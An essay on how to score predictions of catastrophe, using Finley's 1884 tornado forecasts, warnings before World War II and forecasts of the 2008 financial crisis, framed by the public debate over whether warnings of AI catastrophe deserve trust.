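# Predictions of catastrophe that came true, those that failed, and what the record means for AI risk

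## What makes a prediction of disaster correct

A prediction of catastrophe, or warning, is a public statement that a war, financial crash, famine, pandemic or other large harm will or may well happen. Some warnings came true, including ones given before World War II, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. Others, including forecasts of worldwide famine in the 1970s and of a third world war fought with nuclear weapons, have not. This record has drawn new attention since prominent researchers began to warn that artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe, because people on both sides of that dispute cite how earlier warnings turned out.

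In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a foreign virus and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper looked like a crank. He thinks AI is now at that stage. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman claims more broadly that the people who sound least reasonable about AI have the better forecasting record, so the public should listen to them. By contrast, Bailey (2023) argues in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* that doomsayers have a long record of being wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming as threats that were expected to end civilization and so far have not. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats alarm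 about AI as the newest in a line of panics and holds that the earlier ones all proved mistaken.

To know how far to trust the next warning of disaster, one needs to count how many warnings people gave, how many disasters followed them, how many disasters came without warning, and how often nobody warned and nothing happened. Single cases such as COVID-19 and the predicted famines that never came show only that warnings can be right or wrong, which hardly anyone disputes. One also needs to fix the rules for classifying cases in advance, because otherwise one person can count a prediction as a success and another can count it as a failure. For example, Bailey counts predictions of nuclear war among the failures because no such war happened, while Will Petillo, in a passage in the forum post *Memetic Judo #1*, scores nuclear war as "true, but averted". Petillo admits to having drawn up the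 list containing that score from memory.

### Tests for a scorable prediction

Seismologists have had to think about what makes a prediction correct more than most, because people regularly claim to have predicted earthquakes. The United States Geological Survey's *Can you predict earthquakes?* requires a prediction to give the date and time, the location and the magnitude. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction* also requires the probability of the event and the forecaster's reasons for expecting it. These requirements apply to predictions of wars and pandemics with little change. For anyone to be able to score a warning, it must name an event, give a date or time window, state or imply a probability, identify a cause, and have been recorded before the event.

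A prediction must also give the event's size and place, and even that may not be enough. USGS gives the example of a prediction that a magnitude 4 earthquake will strike somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days, which is worthless because an earthquake will always fit it. The predicted event must also be the one for which the forecaster later takes credit. Much of Bregman's case rests on people who correctly foresaw how capable AI would become, which is different from correctly predicting a catastrophe.

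The time window matters more than any other part of a prediction. "There will be another pandemic some day" can never be proved wrong, because the speaker can always go on waiting, whereas "A pandemic will begin within two years" is wrong if two years pass without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic has a 4% chance of starting in any given year. Then the chance that at least one starts within a century is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, and a person who knows nothing about viruses can safely predict it. The chance for a two-year window is only 1 − 0.96², or about 8%, so someone who picks the right two years has either learned something or been lucky.

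A prediction is easier to judge when it has a deadline. Between 1857 and 1966, six similar earthquakes of around magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, on California's San Andreas Fault, at fairly regular intervals. On that basis, the USGS attempted a formal prediction experiment in 1985, and its scientists expected the next earthquake by 1993. It came in 2004, in the right place and at about the right size, but eleven years late. Because the scientists had given a date, everybody could see that the prediction had failed. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau was less specific when he declared in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war". *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) quotes this as a failure, which is a fair reading after 47 years. But Morgenthau came no closer to giving a deadline than saying that the international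 system could not survive "for long", so readers have to decide how long to wait before calling the prediction wrong.

Morgenthau at least made clear how probable he thought disaster was. Most people who warn of disaster write "may well" or "could", which can mean anything from a few percent to near certainty. Bailey quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell telling *Playboy* in 1963 that humanity "may well" become extinct in a nuclear war before the end of the century, and then that the odds were "about three to one against survival". Only the second statement can be scored with any precision, because it means a 75% chance of extinction by 2000. A bet can also reveal a probability, since someone who bets at even odds that an event will happen presumably thinks it at least 50% likely.

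No single outcome can refute a forecast that gives disaster a 10% chance, or Russell's 75%. Mueller jokes that if AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, as some now say, and the decade passes quietly, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right". Such forecasts can still be scored. One common method sets the outcome at 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it does not, subtracts the stated probability and squares the result, so a lower score is better. After a quiet decade, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and Russell's 75% scores 0.56. If the disaster had happened, the 10% forecast would have scored 0.81. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the disasters to which a person gives a 10% chance should occur. One forecast about one event is very little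 evidence of calibration, so Mueller is right to be suspicious of anyone who claims vindication from it.

A 2017 bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker shows why a prediction of disaster needs to specify a cause. Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. COVID-19 met the threshold and the deadline, and The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) declared that Rees had clearly won. The magazine UnHerd more carefully considered the bet open, because the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or had reached humans from bats. In June 2021, Rees and Pinker were still discussing whether anyone could name a winner, in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). The cause would not have mattered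 to a hospital manager deciding how many masks to store, but it matters a good deal for judging the forecaster. Someone who expected a laboratory accident and got a natural outbreak was right about the deaths but wrong about what caused them, and will base the next warning on the same theory.

Finally, the prediction must have been recorded before the event. People who know how an event turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias, and forecasters recalling their own predictions do the same. A dated text guards against this bias, but people can still select only the predictions that came true. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) complains that activists who forecast doom invite the public to look back at what they got right, while ignoring what they got wrong. The remedy is to record and score every prediction the forecaster made.

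### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made a set of tornado forecasts that is still the standard small example of how scoring works (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). From March to May, he divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and stated twice a day whether conditions in each were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes over the next several hours. He treated "favorable" as a forecast that a tornado would come, which counted as correct only if a funnel cloud clearly passed through the district within the stated hours. Every forecast therefore specified an event, a place and a time window, and Finley recorded the days without tornadoes as well as the days with them.

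Any yes-or-no forecast can end in four ways. A warning followed by the disaster it described is a hit, and a warning not followed by it is a false alarm. A disaster that comes without a warning from the forecaster is a miss. If the forecaster gives no warning and nothing happens, that is a correct all-clear. Finley's 2,803 forecasts fall out like this:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
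| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct all-clears | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Every rate used to judge warnings comes from these four numbers. In the table below, a "period" is one district during one forecast.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all forecasts that were right | (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803 | 96.6% |
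| Hit rate | share of tornadoes that followed a warning | 28 ÷ 51 | 54.9% |
| False-alarm rate | share of tornado-free periods with a warning | 72 ÷ 2,752 | 2.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | hit rate divided by false-alarm rate | 0.549 ÷ 0.026 | about 21 |
| Precision of warnings | share of warnings that were hits | 28 ÷ 100 | 28% |
| Base rate of disasters | share of all periods with a tornado | 51 ÷ 2,803 | 1.8% |

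Finley's forecasts were 96.6% accurate. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a person who never looked at a weather map and answered "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, but would have missed every tornado. When a disaster is rare, correct all-clears are easy to get and make up most of the accuracy score. Similarly, a commentator who announces each January that no world war will begin that year will be right almost every time without giving anyone new information.

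Accuracy can even improve as the forecasts get worse. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and withdrawn about half of them. Hits would fall from 28 to 14 and false alarms from 72 to 37. Accuracy would still rise to 97.4%, because most of the withdrawn warnings were false alarms.

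Gilbert subtracted the hits that Finley could have expected by luck. If Finley had scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random, about two would have coincided with a tornado. He got 28, so his forecasts had skill, whatever one thinks of the 96.6%. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another measure the same year, equal to the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley scores 0.52 on it, while someone who always forecasts "no tornado" scores zero.

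The affair also showed how much a score can rise when judges loosen the rules. A meteorologist named Curtis graded Finley's forecasts for June 1885 by dividing the hits by the total of hits, false alarms and misses, which gave a score of 0.21. When Curtis also counted neighboring districts, because the original ones might be too small, the score rose to 0.40. Curtis had an honest reason for the change and still found the result poor, but the score had nearly doubled though Finley's forecasts had not changed. A few years later another meteorologist, Clayton, accepted that judges must allow some latitude but insisted that they state the amount beforehand, to keep out personal bias. Clayton also thought that a forecast is valuable only if it beats what anyone could say from knowing the local climate, a test that the prediction of another pandemic some day fails.

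Finley acknowledged that the 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory, so even in his careful table, some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Two base rates

In arguments about doomsayers, "the base rate" can mean how often a given kind of disaster happens, whether or not anyone warned of it. People also use the term loosely for the precision of warnings, which is how often warnings turn out to be right. In Finley's record, the base rate of tornadoes was 1.8% and the precision of his tornado warnings was 28%.

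The base rate of disasters and the precision of warnings require different evidence. A historian can find the base rate of pandemics by counting pandemics and years, without reading any warnings. To find the precision of pandemic warnings, the historian would have to collect the warnings, including forgotten ones. "World wars are rare, so this one probably won't happen" is an argument from the base rate, while "People who predict world wars are usually wrong" is an argument from precision. Bailey's argument is from precision, and a list of failures cannot establish it without some idea of how many predictions came true. Shumer's example of February 2020 shows only that the precision of warnings is above zero.

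Warnings with low precision can still be informative. Nearly three-quarters of Finley's tornado forecasts were wrong, but random warnings would have been right only about 1.8% of the time, the base rate. A tornado was therefore about fifteen times as likely after one of Finley's warnings as in an average period. High precision can also mislead. A forecaster who gave one warning all season, on the most obviously dangerous afternoon, might reach 100% precision but miss the other 50 tornadoes.

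Specialists mix up these quantities too. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, correctly reports that 72% of the tornado forecasts were false alarms, but it also says the odds were roughly 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. Those odds were actually 28 to 72, or worse than 1 to 2. The figure of 45 is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a tornado forecast when a tornado came with the odds of one when none did. Stephenson cautions against a similar confusion between the false-alarm rate, which for Finley was 2.6%, and the "false alarm ratio", which was 72%. Both count the same 72 false alarms, but the rate divides them by the number of periods without a tornado, and the ratio divides them by the number of tornado forecasts. An admirer of Finley could therefore truthfully quote 2.6%,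 and a critic 72%.

For most disasters, nobody has a table as complete as Finley's. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, noted that even modern tornado warnings yield only part of one, because completing it requires deciding what counts as an occasion when a forecaster could have issued a warning but did not. The problem is worse for wars and financial crises. Few people publish forecasts that no crisis is coming, and the number of correct all-clears depends on the unit of time used. Counting quiet months instead of quiet years gives about twelve times as many, even though the forecasts are no better, so false-alarm rates for such disasters are partly a matter of convention. Precision is less affected because it leaves out the all-clears, but it does require a full list of warnings.

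The precision a forecast needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. CAWCR says forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting a rare event too often when a miss would be very harmful, as with fog at airports. Stephenson notes that failing to forecast a tornado generally does more damage than forecasting one that never appears. But after enough false alarms, people may ignore a real warning, which Stephenson illustrates with the story of the boy who cried wolf.

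## World War II: who expected it and what they expected

World War II began in Europe on September 1, 1939, when Germany invaded Poland. People have since credited John Maynard Keynes, Ferdinand Foch, H. G. Wells and Winston Churchill with foreseeing it. Their predictions look uneven when judged by when each man made his, what kind of war he described and what else he was predicting at the time. The views of four famous men are also weak evidence of what people in general expected. British officials' estimates of the bombing to come and the prices investors paid for government bonds are better evidence.

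### Keynes on the Treaty of Versailles

Keynes, a British economist, resigned from his post at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 and later that year attacked the resulting Treaty of Versailles in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*. He argued that Germany could not pay the reparations the treaty demanded and that trying to collect them would ruin Europe. TheCollector's *How Economist John Maynard Keynes Essentially Predicted World War II* credits him with predicting the instability that led to the war.

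Keynes predicted war only in general terms. He wrote that if the victors set out to impoverish Central Europe, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp", and that a "final civil war" between reaction and revolution would follow before very long. He gave no date, and he was describing a struggle within European societies, whereas the war of 1939 was a war of conquest between states. The Spectator (1946) lists among his failed predictions that Germany would never again attack France. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) quotes a 1937 article in which Keynes gave "the prospect of a European war" as an example of something to which nobody could attach a probability.

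His economic forecasts were more precise, and the young French economist Étienne Mantoux checked them in *The Carthaginian Peace*, written during the war. Mantoux died in action in Bavaria a few days before the fighting in Europe ended. The Spectator's review sets out his main comparisons:

| What Keynes predicted | What Mantoux found |
|---|---|
| European living standards would steadily fall | Ten years after Versailles they had never been higher |
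| Iron output would fall | It rose by 10% |
| German steel output would fall | It rose by 38% |
| German coal output would fall | It rose by more than 30% |
| Germans would save less than before the war | By 1928 savings-bank deposits were growing by 210 million marks a month |
| Reparations would drain Germany of capital | Germany paid 21 billion marks and received 35 to 38 billion from abroad |

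Keynes had scored his own predictions in 1921, with better results. He had predicted that German coal output would fall at least as low as 100 million tons, and in 1920 it was exactly that. He had also predicted a two-thirds vote for Germany in the Upper Silesia plebiscite and set upper and lower limits on the Allies' final claim, and Mantoux concedes that he was right about both. The coal forecast was right after one year but wrong after ten, and because there was no agreed deadline, Keynes could count it as a success and Mantoux could count it as a failure.

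Keynes had also correctly predicted that nobody would ever carry out the reparations clauses. Mantoux replies that Germany was unwilling rather than unable to pay, and that the Allies would not act together to make it pay. He points out that in the six years before 1939 Hitler spent seven and a half times as much on arms as the sum Keynes had declared beyond Germany's means. This is a strong point against Keynes's reasoning, but a dictator's rearmament program is a poor guide to what an elected German government could have sent abroad in the 1920s.

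The Spectator, which admired Mantoux, saw a bigger gap in his case. Keynes had said what would happen if the Allies enforced the reparations plan, and they never did, largely because of his book. His gloomiest forecasts may therefore have been self-defeating predictions, which fail because people act on them. That possibility means their failure doesn't refute Keynes, but they can't be counted as hits either. Equitable Growth's *Refereeing Mantoux-Keynes on the Treaty of Versailles* is harsher on Mantoux's book, finding it little stronger than his review of Keynes's *General Theory*, which it accuses of misrepresenting Keynes. According to Financial History (2019), many authors have examined the predictions, but few did so without hindsight.

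### Foch's twenty years

Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies in 1918, supposedly said of the Treaty of Versailles, "This is not peace. It is an armistice for twenty years." The treaty was signed on June 28, 1919, and war began in Europe on September 1, 1939, so if he did say it, he was off by only about two months.

The evidence that Foch called the Treaty of Versailles a twenty-year armistice is poor. In *Foch and the Twenty Year Armistice*, the history blogger Beach Combing (2016) tried to trace the remark with help from readers. A standard dictionary of quotations cites the memoirs of the French politician Paul Reynaud, published in 1960, but Churchill had printed nearly the same words in 1948 without giving a source. The earliest version Beach Combing found is in the *Leeds Mercury* of October 18, 1939, where a reporter repeats an officer's lunchtime account of a story told by one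 of Foch's aides. In that version, Foch is speaking in November 1918, before the treaty, and says that the war "is postponed for twenty years". Another aide, Charles Bugnet, published a book of Foch's conversation in 1929 that does not include the remark.

Every known version therefore dates from after the war began, when anyone could work out the twenty-year figure. Foch may still have said something similar. Bugnet's quotations show that Foch believed France had squandered its victory, and one of Beach Combing's correspondents suggests that a colleague later condensed his views into one sentence. But the remark cannot count as a successful prediction without an earlier record.

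Foch and Keynes also disagreed about the cause. Foch wanted the French frontier on the Rhine and thought the treaty left Germany too strong, while Keynes thought it treated Germany too harshly. Crediting both men with foreseeing the war means crediting two theories that imply opposite policies. The Spectator observed in 1946 that many people in Britain were sure the treaty had been a disaster but would have struggled to say whether it was too hard or too soft.

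### Wells and Churchill

Wells came close on both place and date. In his novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), written as a history book from the future, war breaks out between Germany and Poland in January 1940 over Danzig, a mainly German port that the treaty had separated from Germany. The real war began four months earlier, after Hitler had demanded Danzig. In the novel, the fighting lasts about ten years without a winner, and then an epidemic kills half of humanity. Danzig was an obvious place for a dispute in 1933, so the date is the more impressive part of the guess. It was still not a forecast, because a novelist does not claim that the story will happen, and Wells gave no probability for it.

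Churchill's warnings about Germany are easier to score because he gave many of them in the House of Commons, where reporters recorded them. On October 5, 1938, days after the Munich agreement gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia, he said that the Nazi regime would engulf the rest within years, or perhaps only months. German troops invaded in March 1939. The prediction was clearly correct, and it named a place and at least a rough time.

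His speech of November 28, 1934 was less accurate. He told the Commons that continuous air attack would drive at least three or four million people out of London into open country, without food or shelter, and that the army would be busy looking after them. London was later bombed, but the mass flight he predicted did not happen. In the same speech he called incendiary bombs the most dangerous form of air attack, and he anticipated their importance better than officials, who were then thinking mostly about gas.

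Churchill was wrong about Japan in 1924. As Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister in charge of the budget, he wanted to hold down naval spending, while the Royal Navy wanted cruisers, fuel and Pacific bases to use against Japan. He asked the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, why Britain and Japan should ever fight, and wrote that he did not see "the slightest chance of it in our lifetime". Japan attacked the British Empire 17 years later, when Churchill was prime minister.

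Maurer (2018), a professor at the US Naval War College, calls Churchill "wrong for the right reasons". Churchill had argued that a war so far from home would be extremely expensive for both sides and that Japan's leaders would see this. He allowed that Japan might strike if Germany or the Soviet Union were already threatening Britain, which is what happened in 1941. He also expected early losses, American help and victory in three or four years, and the Pacific war lasted about three years and nine months. His account of how such a war would go was impressive, but his forecast was still wrong, because if he saw not the slightest chance of war, he must also have thought it very unlikely that Germany would threaten Britain first.

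William Bridgeman, the minister responsible for the navy, came closer than Churchill to identifying the cause of the war. He asked whether a wave of anti-European feeling might bring a militarist government to power in Tokyo, and complained that Churchill's assessment ignored history and "the psychology of the people". But he declined to predict when a war might come. He also wanted money for ships as much as Churchill wanted to save it, so each man's forecast supported his position on the budget.

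Churchill misjudged France as well. According to the International Churchill Society (2016), he was so impressed by how French conservatives and radicals united against Germany in the First World War that he thought their reconciliation was permanent, which misled him between the wars. His speeches on Germany alone therefore make him seem a better forecaster than he was.

### The bombing that Britain expected

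Many people who expected another war thought it would begin with the destruction of London from the air. Baldwin expressed this fear most famously in November 1932, when he told the Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Richard Titmuss traces government planners' estimates of the destruction in *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of his official history of British social policy during the war. Most of the estimates came from the Air Staff, the senior officers who ran the Royal Air Force.

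| Year of estimate | Bombs the enemy might drop |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day on London, indefinitely |
| 1924 | 100 tons on London in the first 24 hours, 75 in the next 24, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day in the first few weeks |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, and perhaps 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first two weeks |

The planners based their estimate of casualties per ton of bombs on the First World War. German aircraft had dropped about 300 tons on Britain in that war, killing 1,413 people and injuring about 3,400, which comes to 16 casualties per ton. In London, sixteen night raids had caused 52 casualties per ton, and two daytime raids had caused 121. The Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton for crowded cities, a third of them deaths. In 1938 civil defense officials raised the figure to 72 after reports from the Spanish Civil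 War that 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona had caused 3,000 casualties.

In 1937 a government committee estimated that a 60-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. This matches 600 tons of bombs a day at 50 casualties per ton. Titmuss describes the practical results in *The Expected Consequences*. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because coffins would require 20 million square feet of timber a month. A committee of psychiatrists thought mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three to four million cases of panic and hysteria within six months. The police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help prevent panic and control the flight from London.

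Gas frightened people most. Officials planning in 1938 assumed that a quarter of the tonnage would be gas, though they admitted that it might not be used. By the end of 1937 the government had already stored 19.5 million gas-mask containers.

The mass attack on London came in September 1940, a year after the war began, and German aircraft never dropped gas on Britain. Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* compares the forecasts with the outcome. About 71,000 metric tons of bombs fell on the United Kingdom over more than five years. At the forecast rate of 700 tons a day, that would have taken a little over three months. Piloted aircraft dropped less on London during the entire war than the planners had expected in the first two weeks. About 60,000 British civilians died, a tenth of the number the 1937 committee had expected in 60 days, and another 86,000 were seriously injured. *The Psychologist*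 gives a similar total of 146,777 killed or seriously injured.

The estimate of casualties per ton of bombs contributed more to the error than the estimate of tonnage. In the raids on large cities in 1940 and 1941, each ton caused 15 to 20 casualties, compared with the expected 50 to 72. The planners had based their figure on a few raids, and by 1937 most senior officials using it did not know where it came from. Titmuss partly excuses the planners because their job was to imagine the worst, and their original estimates described what an enemy might be able to do, though people who used them later treated them as forecasts. Shelters and evacuation also saved lives, so the prediction was partly self-defeating. But he thinks the gap was far too wide to explain by technical reasons alone, and blames exaggerated ideas about bombing and German strength.

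Panic did not reach the expected scale either. The Spectator (1950) noted in its review of Titmuss that officials had to coax people into leaving the cities and that psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted.

The planners underestimated how many people would lose their homes. Each ton of bombs did more damage to houses than they had expected. On average, one ton dropped on a large city drove 80 people from their homes temporarily and 35 permanently, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. The government had prepared for mass death but had too few plans for sheltering homeless survivors.

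The fear of bombing was partly justified. German bombers did attack British cities, and later Allied raids on Germany and Japan killed several hundred thousand civilians. But the British forecasts of how the war would begin were badly exaggerated, and they gave ministers a reason to put off confronting Hitler. Churchill later wrote that ministers who thought of quarreling with him had to picture "ruin and slaughter in London".

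### What investors believed

A government at war may stop paying its debts or let inflation eat away their value, so people who own its bonds have good reason to watch for war. Federle, Greenwood and colleagues assembled more than 300,000 monthly bond prices since 1822 for *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (2026). They found that wars at home cause sharp losses for bondholders, and that military threats alone push down the price of the threatened country's bonds. Worried investors pay less for a bond, which raises its yield, the annual return to someone who buys at the lower price. Old bond prices therefore show roughly how worried investors were on a given date, and unlike memoirs they aren't distorted by hindsight.

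Ferguson uses bond yields to compare the two world wars. In 1914 investors had almost no warning. The yield on German government bonds was 3.90% on June 5 and only 3.95% on July 24, four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and four days before Austria declared war on Serbia. By July 31 it had jumped to 4.11% and the London Stock Exchange had closed for the first time since its founding in 1773. Ferguson argues that if the decades of causes historians list had really made the First World War so probable, more of the well-informed people with money at stake would have noticed.

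Ferguson finds the opposite before 1939. Investors in London began selling German bonds almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. Shares in the arms maker Vickers rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. Money was leaving London more than a year and a half before the war. Ferguson concludes that investors had "priced war in" at least one year ahead, and perhaps three. Some prominent bankers disagreed. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, still said in January 1939 that he did not think war likely that year.

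Investors who did expect war mostly prepared for a repeat of the First World War. The cautious ones bought gold and American shares, as experience from 1914 suggested. Between September 1939 and May 1945, British shares rose by 63% and American shares, measured in pounds, by only 6%, even though London, unlike New York, was within range of German bombers.

Frey and Kucher's *History as Reflected in Capital Markets* (2000) gives a more mixed picture. They studied bonds issued by Germany, Austria, France, Belgium and Switzerland and traded on the Swiss exchange, which stayed open for nearly the whole war. They used a statistical procedure to find sudden, lasting shifts in monthly prices from 1933 to 1948 without specifying the dates of any events, then compared the shifts with what had happened at the time. The overall index fell by 5.6% when Germany introduced conscription in March 1935, by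 7.7% around the invasion of Czechoslovakia in early 1939, and by 26.4% when Germany invaded Poland. German bonds fell 39% in September 1939, beyond the movement common to all the bonds.

Investors who were certain of war would have had no reason to mark bonds down by a quarter when it came. But Frey and Kucher note that markets tend to overreact to news, so even an expected event can cause a drop. Unlike Ferguson, they attribute the early fall in German bonds, between 1933 and 1935, to fear that the Nazis would default on Germany's foreign debts or renegotiate them, which could happen without a war. Ferguson's three years therefore seem too long. The fall from mid-1938 is better evidence, because even Frey and Kucher attribute it to fear of war. On balance, the war did not take investors completely by surprise, as war had in 1914, but many of them still hoped in August 1939 that it would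 not happen.

Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, applied a similar method to Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, where historians have generally written that few people felt threatened before the attacks of 1939 and 1940. They collected daily and weekly bond yields from the four capitals for 1938 to 1940 and again used statistical tests to identify when yields shifted. Yields on Danish bonds in Stockholm rose by 1.36 percentage points around the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939, and by another 2.15 points after the Soviet Union attacked Finland that winter, so at least some investors were worried. But when Germany invaded Denmark on April 9, 1940, the yield briefly rose by 19 points, which shows that investors had not confidently expected the invasion. In Oslo, yields on Norwegian bonds fell in March 1940 after Finland and the Soviet Union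 made peace, less than a month before Germany invaded Norway.

Waldenström and Frey estimated how likely investors had thought war was by dividing the bond yield just before each attack by its peak just after. This gives about 40% for Denmark, 35% for Finland and 54% for Norway. These figures are probably too high, because bonds pay a yield even when nobody fears war, so the method would find some risk even in a perfectly safe country. Norwegian bonds yielded about 7% before the invasion and 13% at the peak. If a normal peacetime yield was 4%, the yield had already risen three of the nine points between its peacetime level and its peak, which suggests a probability nearer 33%. The same correction lowers Finland's figure to about 25%. With or without the correction, investors saw a serious danger of war but thought peace at least about as likely.

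Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, also used government bond yields to study wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and to be surprised when it began, and they had become no better at forecasting in 200 years. If that is right, investors began to worry unusually early about the Second World War, but its outbreak still shocked them, as was typical.

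Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) argue in *Pricing Conflict Risk* that such shocks do not show that investors were wrong. Suppose a bond is worth 100 in peace and 60 in war, and investors correctly put the chance of war at 10%. They will pay 96. If war comes, the price falls by more than a third, even though nobody made a mistake. To show that investors underestimate war in general, one also has to look at the times they feared a war that never came. Chadefaux raises the further difficulty that leaders may be more likely to avoid a war that people see coming. Some of the best predictions of war would then look like false alarms, and the wars that do happen would be the ones investors were least prepared for.

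## The 2008 financial crisis: who warned and what they foresaw

Economists publish forecasts with dates and numbers, so the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis are easier to check than those before World War II.

The crisis grew out of a boom in American housing. In the early 2000s, lenders gave mortgages to more and more people with poor credit (subprime borrowers), and banks packaged the loans into bonds and sold them to investors around the world. House prices began to fall in the summer of 2006, and borrowers started to default. A year later the bonds were losing value quickly, and nobody could tell which banks held the worst of them. Many banks had financed themselves with loans lasting only days or weeks. When lenders refused to renew those loans, the banks faced a run, as they would if depositors had rushed to withdraw their money. The US recession began in December 2007. In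 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the crisis spread to most rich countries. Someone who foresaw all this would have predicted a fall in house prices, a wave of bad mortgage debt, a run on the banks and a worldwide recession.

### Bezemer's twelve

In December 2008 Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said he did not know anyone who had predicted the crisis. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) identifies twelve people who had, including several professors, a stockbroker, a newsletter writer and a Danish graduate student. To qualify, they had to have made the prediction publicly themselves, explained their reasoning, said how a fall in house prices would lead to a recession, and given some idea of when. Their warnings were about the United States, Britain, Australia or Denmark, and most were made between 2000 and 2006.

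Bezemer found that they all worried about debt and that some of them used "flow of funds" models, a kind of bookkeeping for a whole economy. In such a model, every payment by households, companies, banks or the government is income for someone else, and every loan is one party's asset and another's debt. If banks lend more than people need to produce and buy goods, the extra money goes into houses and shares and raises their prices. The owners can then borrow more against them, which raises prices again. Debts grow faster than the incomes that must repay them, and spending comes to depend on new loans. This can go on for years, but then even a slowdown in borrowing is enough to cause a recession.

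Official forecasters mostly used models that left debt out. The Washington University Macro Model, which American policymakers used, had about 600 variables but none for debt or credit flows. In September 2007 the chairman of the firm that sold it put the chance of a recession below 50%. A month earlier the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, was still forecasting a soft landing for the United States, as Bezemer noted in *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* (2009).

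Several of the twelve made forecasts precise enough to check:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Harrison, 2005 | The British property market would turn in late 2007 or early 2008 | House prices began falling in November 2007 |
| Dean Baker, November 2006 | US output would shrink by 0.7% in 2007 | It grew by 2% |
| Peter Schiff, early 2007 | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would fail | The US government took them over in September 2008 |
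| Jakob Madsen, 2007 | Danish house prices would fall by up to 40% | They had fallen 12% by the end of 2008 |
| Eric Janszen, December 2007 | US shares would fall by about 40% in a year | The Dow Jones index fell by 41% |

Harrison and Janszen came very close. But Bezemer searched only for people who had been right, and among the thousands who comment on the economy, some will be right by luck. He acknowledged this, comparing such people to a stopped clock, but argued that his twelve had reasoned alike, whereas lucky guessers would have had many different reasons.

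They may have reasoned alike because he chose people who explained how falling house prices would cause a recession, and almost any such explanation would mention debt. Only three of the twelve, Wynne Godley, Michael Hudson and Steve Keen, had built explicit models of money flows. Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in property prices, and Schiff and the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer followed the Austrian school of economics, which holds that lasting growth comes from saving and production.

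Bezemer also did not count people who used flow-of-funds models and were wrong. To show that the models predict crises, he would have had to collect every forecast made with them, including false alarms and false reassurances. His study refutes Stevens, because some people clearly did predict a recession caused by housing, but it cannot show how often such warnings are right. Bezemer was generous about dates too. Richebächer qualified partly by writing in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", and prices rose for another five years.

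### Four warnings in detail

Bezemer left Raghuram Rajan off his list because Rajan gave no date. Yet Rajan explained the danger inside the financial system better than most of the people on the list. Then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he gave this explanation in an August 2005 speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, published as *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan 2005).

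Rajan argued that fund managers gained by taking risks their clients couldn't see, because they earned much more when their investments did well and lost little when they did badly. The easiest risks to hide were those of rare but very large losses. A manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default, for example, collects steady fees and looks skillful until the borrower defaults. Managers also copied one another, since a manager who fails along with everyone else can easily find another job. Banks had sold much of the risk of their mortgages but kept the most volatile part. In the panic of 1998, investors who trusted the banks had moved money into them, and the banks had lent it to companies that needed it. Rajan feared that this would not happen next time, because the banks themselves now depended on the markets.

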